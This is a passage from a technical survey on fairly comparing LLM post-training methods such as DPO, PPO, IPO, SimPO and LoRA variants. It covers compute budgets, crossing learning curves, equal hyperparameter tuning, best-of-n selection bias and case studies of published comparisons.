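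| The loss, which contrasts two responses, is at fault | Run SFT on the better response of each pair instead | The gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The models are too small | Train models of up to 11 billion weights | The gap narrowed slowly but remained |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Offline training on the saved pairs in their original order repeats the online run exactly, apart from hardware noise, and shuffling changes only that order. With IPO, shuffling removed most of online training's advantage, so it seems to matter that each response comes from a model close to the current one. But with the SFT loss, offline training on the shuffled pairs did about as well as online training, and the variety of the responses may be enough to explain the gap in that case.

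These results show how the methods compare at equal drift, but not at equal compute. Online training also had to generate responses and train a preference model, and Tang and colleagues deliberately did not account for compute. Compute mattered when Noukhovitch and colleagues ran PPO with increasingly out-of-date rollouts. Every version followed the same curve of win rate against KL, so they tied at equal KL. But the versions with older rollouts moved along the curve more slowly, and some needed far more training to reach the same point.

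Holding KL equal can also penalize long answers. The KL divergence of a response adds up over its tokens, so a method that teaches the model to write longer answers tends to reach the KL budget sooner, even if it changes each token's probabilities no more than the other method does.

### Learning curves that cross

Choosing a budget still leaves the question of how much of it to allow. One method can improve faster early on and another can end higher, so a single endpoint may give either result. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the score after compute C with this curve:

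R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the final level the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the method has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A therefore describes how good the method can get, while C_mid and B describe how quickly it gets there.

Two hypothetical methods, X and Y, both start at 40 and have B = 1. X has a final level of 70 and reaches half its gain after 10 GPU-hours. Y has a final level of 80 but takes 40 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

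| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | **55.0** | 48.0 |
| 40 | **64.0** | 60.0 |
| 80 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 160 | 68.2 | **72.0** |
| 640 | 69.5 | **77.6** |

X wins below 80 GPU-hours and Y wins above that. If we instead measure the compute needed to reach a target score, the winner also depends on the target we choose. X reaches 60 in half the time Y takes, but never reaches 72.

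The effect of choosing one kind of budget over another also depends on the budget's size. Suppose one update takes one GPU-hour for X and two for Y. On the same two curves, Y leads by 70.0 to 65.7 after 60 updates each, but X leads by 65.7 to 64.0 after 60 GPU-hours each.

Khatri and colleagues found crossings like this in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on maths problems and fitted the curve to its pass rate on held-out problems. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the fitted final level from 61.0% to 64.5%, but moved the midpoint from 2,542 to 10,909 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs suggested an error margin of about two points for the final level, so the 3.5-point difference is probably real. A team that compared the two batch sizes for a few thousand GPU-hours would have chosen the smaller one. Allowing longer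 responses also raised the final level and delayed the midpoint.

Other choices, including how the code normalizes advantages, mostly changed the speed. In early experiments on a simple recipe, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the final level from 52% to 61%. Removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference on the 8-billion-weight model. The rest of the recipe can therefore affect whether a component raises the final level or only the speed.

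Tan and colleagues found that, at equal compute, a 32-billion-parameter model led a 72-billion-parameter one early in training because it could make more updates, but the larger model learned more when both trained on the same number of problems.

Fitted curves can forecast results beyond the end of a run, within limits. Khatri and colleagues used the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run to predict how it would end. But the forecast depends on the formula, and a power law fitted to the same half predicted an eventual pass rate of 100% when the run was levelling off near 65%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears too late for most runs with limited compute to reach it. In maths, it found extrapolation reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but extrapolation was less reliable in coding and planning. A final level estimated from a short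 run is therefore close to a guess, and measured scores at several budgets are better evidence.

Checkpoints from one long run can supply those scores if the learning rate stays constant, as it did in Khatri and colleagues' runs. In many runs, however, the rate falls gradually to near zero. Halfway through such a run the rate is still high, so a checkpoint taken then may score worse than a finished run planned to be half as long. Comparing that checkpoint with another method's finished short run would put the long run at a disadvantage.

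### Giving the cheaper method the spare compute

When the method that uses more compute wins, the extra compute could be the reason. Researchers can test this by giving the other method the same amount, but they often don't. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained models on GSM8K and found that, at 1.5 billion weights, an online method related to GRPO reached 58.0% and SFT reached 54.4%. The online run took about six times as long, so we can't tell from these results whether SFT would have closed the 3.6-point gap with six times the training or more examples. At 0.5 billion weights, the online method used 46 times as much compute and scored slightly below the best offline methods, so that comparison doesn't need the equal-compute test.

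The method that needs less compute can use the difference in at least three ways. In the previous section's worked example, PPO used 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations and DPO used 3.4 × 10¹⁸. DPO could make a second pass over its data, or one pass over about twice as many pairs. It could also keep the same training and add best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses to each prompt and a reward model picks one. Trying only one of these options risks wasting the compute, since more epochs, for instance, may only cause overfitting. A fair control tries several and chooses among them on validation data.

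Tang and colleagues' offline runs are a partial control of this kind. Some lasted 20,000 updates, while the online run lasted 4,000. An online update needs about 12N operations per token, including generation and ranking, and an offline update needs 8N. The longest offline runs therefore used roughly three times as much compute as the online run, excluding preference model training. They still did not reach the online run's peak, so a lack of updates is unlikely to explain why offline training fell short.

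Sampling new responses may be a better use of spare compute than making more passes over old ones. Chaudhry tested an iterated form of RFT that drew new responses from the latest model in each of three rounds. On a selected set of problems, ordinary RFT trailed GRPO by 10.9 points, and the iterated version recovered 3.2 of those points without sampling more responses in total. With enough rounds, though, RFT becomes an online method. Comparing it with GRPO would then measure what GRPO's loss adds to online sampling, not how online training differs from offline training.

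Best-of-n is a demanding control when a program can check the answers. Chaudhry's base model solved 98% of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts, slightly more than the GRPO models did. On the full test set, with one attempt per problem, it solved 67% and the GRPO models solved 74–79%. So GRPO mainly made success on the first attempt more likely. A user could get the same benefit by sampling the base model repeatedly, but only if they can check which answer is right.

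Repeated sampling also takes extra compute for every prompt, while training takes it only once. In the worked example, one 500-token response takes 7 × 10¹² operations. Best-of-4 adds three more responses and four passes through a reward model of the same size, or about 4.9 × 10¹³ extra operations per prompt. Training that reward model uses 2.5 × 10¹⁸ of DPO's spare 3.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the remainder covers best-of-4 for about 25,000 prompts. Beyond that number, DPO with best-of-4 uses more total compute than PPO.

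## Giving every method equal tuning

Researchers commonly tune a new method but run its rival at fixed default settings, according to *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Running both methods at the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because the same value of a setting can have different effects in different losses.

### Why the same β or learning rate acts differently in each loss

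DPO and its close relative IPO both have a β, and both work on the same quantity. Let u be the log-probability that the chosen response has gained relative to the reference model, minus the log-probability that the rejected one has gained. DPO's loss is −log σ(βu) and IPO's is (u − 1/(2β))². The slope of each loss gives the strength with which training widens the gap u:

DPO: β · σ(−βu)

IPO: 1/β − 2u

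At the start of training u is zero, so the gradient's strength is β/2 for DPO and 1/β for IPO. With β = 0.1, these are 0.05 and 10, a 200-fold difference. Lowering β to 0.01 makes DPO's gradient ten times smaller and IPO's ten times larger.

With β = 0.1, IPO's first steps under plain gradient descent would be 200 times as long as DPO's. Adam removes most of that difference, but it doesn't change which pairs contribute most to the gradient. IPO stops widening a pair's gap when it reaches 5 and narrows it again if it goes further, whereas DPO's gradient for a pair at that gap is still 76% of its initial size. Training therefore stops widening a pair's gap at different times under the two losses, and there is no reason to expect one learning rate to suit both.

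Response length matters too, since SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens and DPO adds them up. For a response of 333 tokens, a β of 1 in SimPO gives each token the same weight as a β of 0.003 in DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that these values worked best for the two losses on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Across all eight losses in their study, the best β on that model ranged from 0.0003 to 1.

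### How one learning rate can pick the winner

*Learning Rate Matters* surveyed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 of them reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one paper tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. *Learning Rate Matters* then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants. One variant, PiSSA, starts the adapter from the largest components of the pretrained weights instead of from zero. The scores below are for a 1-billion-weight Gemma model trained with SFT on maths problems, averaged over three runs.

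| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA − LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.12 | 13.67 | +4.55 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.54 | 20.68 | +3.14 |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.46 | 19.11 | −1.35 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.83 | 15.53 | −4.30 |
| Each at its best | 20.46 | 20.68 | +0.22 |

Comparing PiSSA and LoRA at a fixed learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would show PiSSA ahead by half, while fixing the rate at 1.1 × 10⁻³ would show a clear win for LoRA. Tuning the rate separately for each method leaves a gap of 0.22 points, well within the run-to-run variation of about 0.8.

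The curvature of the loss explains part of the difference. Along a direction with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If η is greater than 2/λ, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. A sharper loss therefore needs a lower rate. On a small Qwen model, PiSSA started with about ten times LoRA's curvature and did best at a tenth of LoRA's learning rate. Learning rate tracked curvature less closely for two other variants, which had up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but needed a rate only 18 times lower.

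All ten methods finished within 0.84 points of each other on the small Qwen model. Only four of the variants were tested on the larger models, where the spread was 0.4 to 1.8 points. The spread reached 2.15 points on a coding task at rank 4, so small real differences may remain at particular ranks. *Learning Rate Matters* also names a variant it did not test, LoRA-One, whose developers reported a gain of about two points after a full learning-rate search.

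Tuning the batch size helped PiSSA much less than tuning the learning rate. With the learning rate held at 2 × 10⁻⁵, the best of three batch sizes reached 16.1%. Tuning the learning rate reached about 20.6% at any of those batch sizes. Two methods can therefore have the same number of trials and still be unequally tuned if one method's trials vary a setting that has little effect.

### A tuning procedure

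A fair search needs decisions about where to look, how often, and what to do with the winner:

1. List the settings that matter for each method and choose a range for each one, centred on values that the method's own users recommend. Space the values by ratios, since doubling a learning rate matters about as much at 10⁻⁶ as at 10⁻⁴. The ranges should be equally wide in this sense, but they needn't contain the same numbers.
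2. Give every method the same number of trials, with settings drawn at random from its ranges.
3. Choose the winner on validation data that plays no part in the reported result. If a benchmark has no validation set, set aside some of its prompts.
4. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, extend the range and continue, and give the other methods the same number of extra trials.
5. Train the chosen setting again with new seeds and score those runs on the test data.

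The learning-rate search by Alderete and colleagues followed most of these steps. Few papers give readers enough information to check whether a search was fair. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues examined 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. About three quarters reported at least some of their best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the ranges searched.

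Step 4 is easy to skip, even in a very large study. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on a Gemma model with 2 billion weights. They asked the methods' developers which settings to search, then tried three values for each of three settings, or 27 combinations per algorithm on each task. IPO, an online version of DPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (a simpler ancestor of PPO) and training on the best of several samples ranked highest, ahead of PPO.

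Spangher and colleagues tuned every algorithm over the same learning rates: 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. For 15 algorithms on three tasks, 30 of the 45 best rates were 10⁻⁷, the lowest in the grid. Nine more were 5 × 10⁻⁷, which isn't in the grid the paper describes, and none was 10⁻⁵. They conclude that cautious updates work well, but the search may also have stopped too early to find the best rates. PPO did best at the lowest rate on two of the three tasks and DPO on all three, so either could have improved at a lower rate, by an unknown amount. The ranking holds for this grid but might change if the grid were extended to 10⁻⁸.

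### How much the best of several runs gains by luck

The more settings a researcher tries, the higher the best score will be, even if the settings make no difference. Dodge and colleagues give a formula for the size of this effect. The best of n random trials is below some score v only if all n are, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(one trial ≤ v)ⁿ

Suppose a researcher has finished B trials and sorted their scores from lowest, v₁, to highest, v_B. The expected best score after n trials is then about

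Σᵢ vᵢ · [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ]

The term in square brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn from the list. This estimate requires no extra training because the trials have already been run.

It is slightly too low, as Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved. The formula allows the same trial to come up twice in one draw, which wastes a draw. Their version averages the best score over every set of n different trials:

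Σᵢ vᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(B, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. With four trials that scored 60, 64, 65 and 71, the two formulas give these results:

| Trials allowed (n) | Original formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| 2 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| 3 | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |

The error can make the wrong method look best, as happened with the original formula for n from 20 to 25 in a simulation with 25 trials per method. Resampling the trials to get an error margin also works badly. With 50 trials, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20. Both formulas are safest when n is well below the number of trials run.

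The same reasoning shows how tuning can create a lead between two identical methods. Suppose their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 pp from run to run. The best of n runs then exceeds the average run by this much:

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess (pp) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

A researcher who runs one method 20 times, reports its best score and runs the other method only once will find an average lead of about 1.9 percentage points. If the researcher runs both methods 20 times and reports the best score for each, both scores rise by the same amount and the lead disappears on average.

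Scoring the winning model on new data removes only part of the excess. Some of the variation comes from scoring, such as which prompts the test happens to contain, and some comes from real differences between the trained models. If each accounts for half the variance, the winning model will still be about 0.9 pp above average on new test data, even though the method that produced it is no better. Only a new training run brings the expected excess down to zero, which is why step 5 calls for both new seeds and test data.

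### Eight preference losses in one search

Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight offline preference losses on the same data. They added a parameter β to ORPO and ASFT that multiplies the scores inside the loss, and setting it to 1 recovers the original preference term. They found the best learning rate for each loss at β = 1, then measured how much tuning β improved the score further.

On the 8-billion-weight model, tuning β raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare each answer with a fixed competitor's, and corrects the win rate for length. With β left at 1, ORPO would have scored about 24.8%, two points below tuned DPO. With a tuned β it scored 28.25%, 1.4 points above DPO. The effect was larger on a summarization task with a 3-billion-weight model, where tuning raised ASFT from about 44% to 87%. The other seven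 losses scored between 90% and 93%, so a comparison at β = 1 would have greatly exaggerated ASFT's slight disadvantage.

The study went beyond tuning when it moved ORPO's SFT term into a separate stage. In a smaller experiment, ORPO scored 14.8% as published and 24.1% with the separate SFT stage, while DPO scored 23.4%. The main results are therefore a good test of ORPO's preference term but don't show where the published method would rank.

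The table below gives the best AlpacaEval 2 scores after tuning. The first four losses depend on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The other four raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately.

| Loss | Compares the two responses | Settings tried, 8B | Score, 3B (%) | Score, 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 18 | 11.43 | 26.82 |
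| IPO | Yes | 18 | 11.24 | 28.18 |
| SimPO | Yes | 7 | 10.56 | 27.65 |
| ORPO | Yes | 24 | 10.67 | 28.25 |
| APO-Zero | No | 28 | 10.36 | 23.15 |
| NCA | No | 36 | 10.33 | 23.21 |
| Cal-DPO | No | 24 | 10.62 | 23.19 |
| ASFT | No | 24 | 10.63 | 20.82 |

At 3 billion weights, all eight losses finished within 1.1 points of each other, and the comparing losses led by 0.49 on average. At 8 billion, their lead was 5.13 points, and the weakest of them beat the strongest of the others by 3.6. The two groups also separated fully on Mistral 7B, another chat model. The 3B result is less close to a tie than it looks in the table, since the comparing losses also led by 1.4 points on a second chat benchmark, with no overlap between the groups. On maths problems, the groups overlapped at 7 billion weights and separated at 14 billion.

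The search was less equal than planned. The team tried one learning rate for SimPO at 8B instead of four, and dropped the lowest rate for DPO and IPO because their scores were already falling as the rate went down. In all, the comparing losses had 67 trials and the others had 112. This imbalance strengthens the main finding because, as Dodge and colleagues point out, if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it a larger one won't change the result.

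At 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tried, and APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO at the lowest, so a wider grid could raise scores in both groups. The best β was inside the range tried for all eight methods. The team also appears to have chosen settings by the same AlpacaEval 2 score that it reports. With a standard error of about 0.8 points per score, luck could lift the best of 24 equally good settings by up to 1.6 points. That is too little to explain the five-point gap between the groups, but it is more than the spread among DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO. The results therefore favor losses that compare the two responses, but give little reason to choose among those four.

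Gorbatovski and colleagues offer an explanation for the gap. If a chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one 1, adding 10 to both doesn't change a loss that uses only their difference. A loss that treats them separately keeps lowering the rejected score even though the order is already right. They suggest that this uses capacity the model could have applied to harder pairs. The effect would be small when a task is so easy that the model has capacity to spare, or so hard that no loss works well. A simulation with tiny networks followed this pattern, but it doesn't prove that language models do the same.

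### Average performance against peak performance

Tuning helps some methods more than others, so the better method can depend on how many trials the user can afford. Suppose method X averages 70 over its settings with a standard deviation of 1, and method Y averages 69 with a standard deviation of 2. Under normal distributions, the expected best scores are:

| Trials | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
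| 1 | **70.0** | 69.0 |
| 2 | **70.6** | 70.1 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| 20 | 71.9 | **72.7** |

One method can be the better choice for someone who will train once or twice, and another for someone who can search over many settings. Dodge and colleagues found this in text classification, where logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did better than a neural network for up to about ten trials and worse after that. They also revisited a published finding that freezing a pretrained text model works better than training it further. The finding held when they searched for between six hours and a day, but with ten days, further training worked better.

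Ahrabian and colleagues compared the preference methods DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, their own version of DPO that divides each log-probability ratio by the length of the response. They trained Phi-3 Medium on safety data and scored its answers with a reward model. At their best settings, the three methods had average scores within 0.05 of each other, with DPO at 1.6. In direct comparisons, DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time at the best settings and 44.3% of the time at the 75th percentile, where settings are better than three quarters of those tried. Many DPO runs barely improved on the SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as a starting point, mainly because it is less sensitive to its settings.

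However, a percentile depends on the range of settings as well as on the method. The search covered a 50-fold range of β for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.5. For SimPO it covered a 2.5-fold range of β and a roughly threefold range of γ, the target margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. A wider range includes more poor settings, which lowers the 75th percentile even if the method is no more fragile. The search also tried 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but only five values of β for DPO, so SimPO had nearly five times as many chances to get a high score by luck. Ahrabian and colleagues extended each range until scores levelled off or became very erratic, which reduces the effect of the unequal ranges. Drawing the same number of settings from equally wide ranges would be a cleaner test of sensitivity.

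The results of Gorbatovski and colleagues show how much a ranking can depend on one good run. At 8B, ORPO had the highest score of the eight losses, 28.25%, but its three best settings averaged 25.67%, the lowest average among the four losses that compare responses. IPO had the highest three-setting average, 27.07%.

### Whether untuned defaults reflect real use

Tuning every method takes a lot of compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days, and Ahrabian and colleagues used roughly 86,000 GPU-hours. Since most people who train a model will use the default settings, comparing defaults is reasonable, provided that every method runs at its own default and the conclusion is about defaults. This doesn't justify tuning only the new method.

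But the default of a new method may have come from a search on the very benchmark that the paper reports, while the default of an older method came from other models and data. The values of β that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best show how much this could matter:

| Task and model | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chat, Llama 3B | 0.01 | 1 | 0.2 |
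| Chat, Llama 8B | 0.003 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chat, Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Maths, Qwen 7B | 0.1 | 20 | 0.001 |
| Maths, Qwen 14B | 0.05 | 20 | 0.005 |

The best β varies 33-fold for DPO, 40-fold for SimPO and 700-fold for ORPO. Some of this variation may be noise, because the best value can shift a long way when the score hardly depends on β. SimPO's best value of 20 was the highest tried on the 7B model. Still, a default taken from chat training could be far off for maths. A fairer test of defaults would tune each method's settings on some tasks and score them on others, which is also closer to how people use defaults.

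### Whether equal trials favour simple methods

A method with few settings is easier to tune. With three values per setting, a grid for two settings takes 9 trials and a grid for four takes 81, so a limit of 20 trials covers all of the first grid but only about a quarter of the second. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that an equal number of trials doesn't by itself make a comparison fair when the methods have different search spaces.

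How much this matters depends on the question. If the question is which method does best with a fixed amount of effort, difficulty in tuning should count against a method, and one that needs 80 trials should lose to one that needs 10. But 20 trials may be too few for the more complicated method if the question is which one can reach the highest score. The best-of-n curve helps show whether 20 is enough. If going from 10 to 20 trials still raises one method's expected best score by two points and the other's by almost nothing, the first needs a longer search. A small rise isn't enough evidence, because luck alone raises the expected best score by about a third of a standard deviation between 10 and 20 trials.

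Random search also makes extra settings easier to handle. A 9-trial grid over two settings tests three values of each, while nine random trials test nine values of each. If only the learning rate matters much, random search explores it just as thoroughly however many other settings the method has. Another option is to fix the minor settings at recommended values, but the best values can vary between models and tasks. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept SimPO's ratio of γ to β at the recommended 0.5 for Llama 8B, and a search on Mistral confirmed that value. On maths problems, however, the best ratio was 0.8 for the 7B model and 0.05 for the 14B model.

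An equal number of trials also doesn't mean equal compute. In the earlier worked example, one PPO run used about twice as many operations as one DPO run, so 20 trials of each would give PPO the larger budget. Trial counts also leave out some tuning, such as the years of experience behind DPO's usual ranges, or the work of Xu and colleagues, who set out to improve PPO until it surpassed DPO. Publishing the settings and score of every trial, including the failed ones, would at least let readers calculate the expected best score for any budget.

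## Strong baselines, and the case of DPO against PPO

In 2023, DPO looked better than PPO. A year later, two larger studies found that PPO did better. The methods had hardly changed, but researchers ran PPO differently, trained on different data and tested different skills. Equal tuning budgets do not prevent this kind of reversal, because searching over learning rates cannot fix a poor reward model or supply a missing implementation detail.

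### The PPO baselines in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, and the quality of the PPO baseline varied from task to task.

For the first task, models continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so Rafailov and colleagues could compare the methods at equal KL divergence. They took care over PPO in this task, normalizing its rewards, tuning its settings and trying four KL targets. They also trained one version of PPO on the classifier's scores. DPO still achieved higher reward at every level of KL.

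The second task was to summarize Reddit posts. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won 61% of these comparisons and PPO won 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. This setting controls how random the output is. Rafailov and colleagues note that they hardly tuned β for DPO, but they describe no tuning of PPO for this task either.

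When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 was the judge, the winner depended on the prompt. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked which one covered the main points better, and 54% when the prompt also asked for conciseness. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because GPT-4's judgments then agreed better with people's.

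For the third task, dialogue, they did not train a PPO model. They tried one that another developer had released, but found no prompt or temperature that made it beat Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model with no alignment training, so they used best-of-128 sampling instead, as "a rough proxy for PPO-level performance". DPO did about as well as this proxy or better. The released model had probably failed in training, so replacing it was reasonable, but the result doesn't show how DPO would have compared with a working PPO run.

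Only the summarization task therefore compared DPO with PPO on human preference data, and DPO's lead there was four points.

### Three changes that rescued PPO on code

Xu and colleagues noticed that leading commercial chatbots used PPO while DPO led academic benchmarks, and suspected that the academic PPO runs were weak. They tested this partly on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's five attempts passed the tests. With a 34-billion-weight Code Llama model, plain PPO solved less than half as many introductory problems as SFT. Xu and colleagues then added three changes to PPO, one after another. The last column below shows the same changes on a dialogue task with a 7-billion-weight model, scored by a reward model that was not used in training.

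| Training | APPS introductory (%) | APPS interview (%) | APPS competition (%) | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.532 |
| Plain PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.706 |
| + advantage normalization | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 0.716 |
| + larger batch | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 0.718 |

Advantage normalization subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides by the standard deviation. In the APPS runs, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose one program in ten passes, but the value model wrongly predicts a reward of 5 for all of them. The raw advantages are +5 for the program that passed and −5 for the nine that failed, so most of the update pushes the model away from its usual output. Normalization turns them into +3 and −0.33. A correct prediction of 1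 would give the same normalized values, so normalization removes the effect of a constant error in the value model.

The larger batch helps when success is rare. Plain PPO used 64 responses per batch, while Xu and colleagues' default was 512. If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, a batch of 64 has a 53% chance of containing no correct program, compared with 0.6% for a batch of 512. A larger batch also averages out more of the noise in each update.

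The third change lets the reference model follow the trained one. After each update, the training code sets the reference model's weights to

m · (old reference weights) + (1 − m) · (current policy weights)

where m is slightly below 1. The KL penalty then limits how fast the model drifts, not how far. Xu and colleagues argue that a fixed reference can hold the model too close to its SFT starting point on hard tasks. With a moving reference, however, PPO no longer pursues the fixed-reference objective from which DPO's loss follows, so the two methods are no longer solving the same problem.

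Xu and colleagues credit the larger batch with the biggest benefit, but in their results advantage normalization gave the largest gain at every APPS level, although the order in which they added the changes may have affected this. Normalization was already common practice. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared its own PPO code with four other open-source implementations, and all five normalized advantages. The 18.0% figure therefore comes from an unusually weak form of PPO. With normalization alone, PPO roughly matched SFT.

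On dialogue, the three changes together added only 0.012 to the score. PPO without them already scored 0.706, well above the 0.611 that Xu and colleagues got from DPO, so leaving them out can't explain why other researchers had found DPO ahead in chat.

### What DPO and PPO each received

Xu and colleagues then compared the improved PPO with DPO and with an iterated form of DPO, which samples new responses from the model, labels them with a reward model or with tests, and trains on the resulting pairs.

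| Task and model | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue score, 7B | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | **0.718** |
| APPS introductory, 7B (%) | **30.0** | – | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| APPS introductory, 13B (%) | 33.7 | – | 33.0 | **36.4** |
| APPS introductory, 34B (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | **44.4** |
| CodeContests, 34B (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | **22.4** |

CodeContests is a harder set of programming problems. On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. The abstract describes PPO as surpassing other alignment methods "in all cases". PPO beat both forms of DPO throughout, but SFT scored slightly higher than PPO at all three difficulty levels of APPS with the 7-billion-parameter model.

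PPO had several advantages besides its algorithm. On the coding tasks, it trained the model on test results for each new program the model wrote. Plain DPO on CodeContests used only programs from the dataset, which the model had not written. On APPS, iterated DPO used pairs built from five sampled programs per problem, while PPO made 16 passes through the problems with new samples each time, so it tested at least 16 programs per problem.

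In dialogue, iterated DPO kept DPO's loss but closed 63% of the gap between DPO's and PPO's scores. Most of PPO's lead over ordinary DPO in dialogue may therefore come from training on newly sampled responses that a reward model has scored.

Xu and colleagues also tuned PPO more than DPO. For DPO, they fixed β at 0.1 and the learning rate at 10⁻⁶, and searched only over batch sizes. For PPO, they developed the three changes above and chose the best checkpoint on validation data, a step they don't mention for DPO. In a later check, varying β from 0.05 to 0.2 changed DPO's dialogue score by at most 0.014, but this range may have been too high. Ivison and colleagues settled on a β of 0.01 for DPO, and Gorbatovski and colleagues' best values for chat were no higher.

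DPO's score of zero on CodeContests is especially hard to interpret. The model was writing meaningless code after one epoch, which shows that DPO can fail badly on this data at these settings. The result doesn't show how well DPO could do with a lower learning rate or another β.

### How filtering the data changed the winner on safety

Xu and colleagues put more effort into DPO in their safety experiments. The dataset, SafeRLHF, labels each response in a pair as safe or unsafe and records which is more helpful and which is safer. They treated the more helpful response as chosen if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise.

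A general instruction-following model trained with DPO gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Three changes raised this rate without changing DPO's loss. Adding a stage of SFT on the dataset's safe responses raised it to 71.8%, removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised it to 80.8%, and removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8%.

The last filter, which removed pairs with two safe responses, lowered DPO's helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86. Those were the only remaining pairs in which the preferred response was chosen for its helpfulness, so without them the data had no examples that favoured a helpful answer over a refusal.

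In the main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained with DPO on the fully filtered data and with PPO on all the pairs. They concluded that both methods reduced harm but PPO's answers were more helpful. They also trained with PPO on the filtered data and reported those results only in an appendix.

| Preference pairs used | DPO safe (%) | DPO helpfulness | PPO safe (%) | PPO helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
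| All | 71.8 | −1.62 | **99.5** | **1.69** |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 | **92.6** | **5.88** |
| Without pairs of two safe responses either | **95.8** | **−2.86** | 94.9 | −8.04 |

When both methods use the same pairs, PPO leads in the first two rows and DPO leads in the third. On the fully filtered data, PPO's reward model had learned only about safety, and the PPO model often declined to answer. DPO had the extra SFT stage in every row, while PPO's first-row result came without it. With that stage, PPO reached 99.6% and 4.47.

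These results favour PPO as long as the data contain some information about helpfulness. They also show that the published 4.55-point gap in helpfulness combines the effects of the method and the filter.

DPO also depended more than PPO on its starting model in code tasks. On APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, DPO averaged 12.8% when it started from an SFT model and 0.24% when it started from the pretrained one. PPO averaged 15.1% from the SFT model and 13.8% from the pretrained one. Skipping SFT would have widened PPO's lead from about two points to more than 13.

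### Separating the algorithm from the data

Ivison and colleagues varied the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts that PPO samples responses to. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and scored it on 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model averaged 56.8.

| Factor | Change | Effect on the average score (points) |
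|---|---|---|
| Preference data | From the worst to the best of 14 datasets, with DPO | +9.5 |
| Algorithm | From DPO to PPO, on each of five datasets | +0.1 to +1.2, mean +0.7 |
| Reward model | From 13 to 70 billion weights, on the best dataset | +0.6 |
| PPO's prompts | Adding maths and coding prompts | −0.3 to −0.7 |

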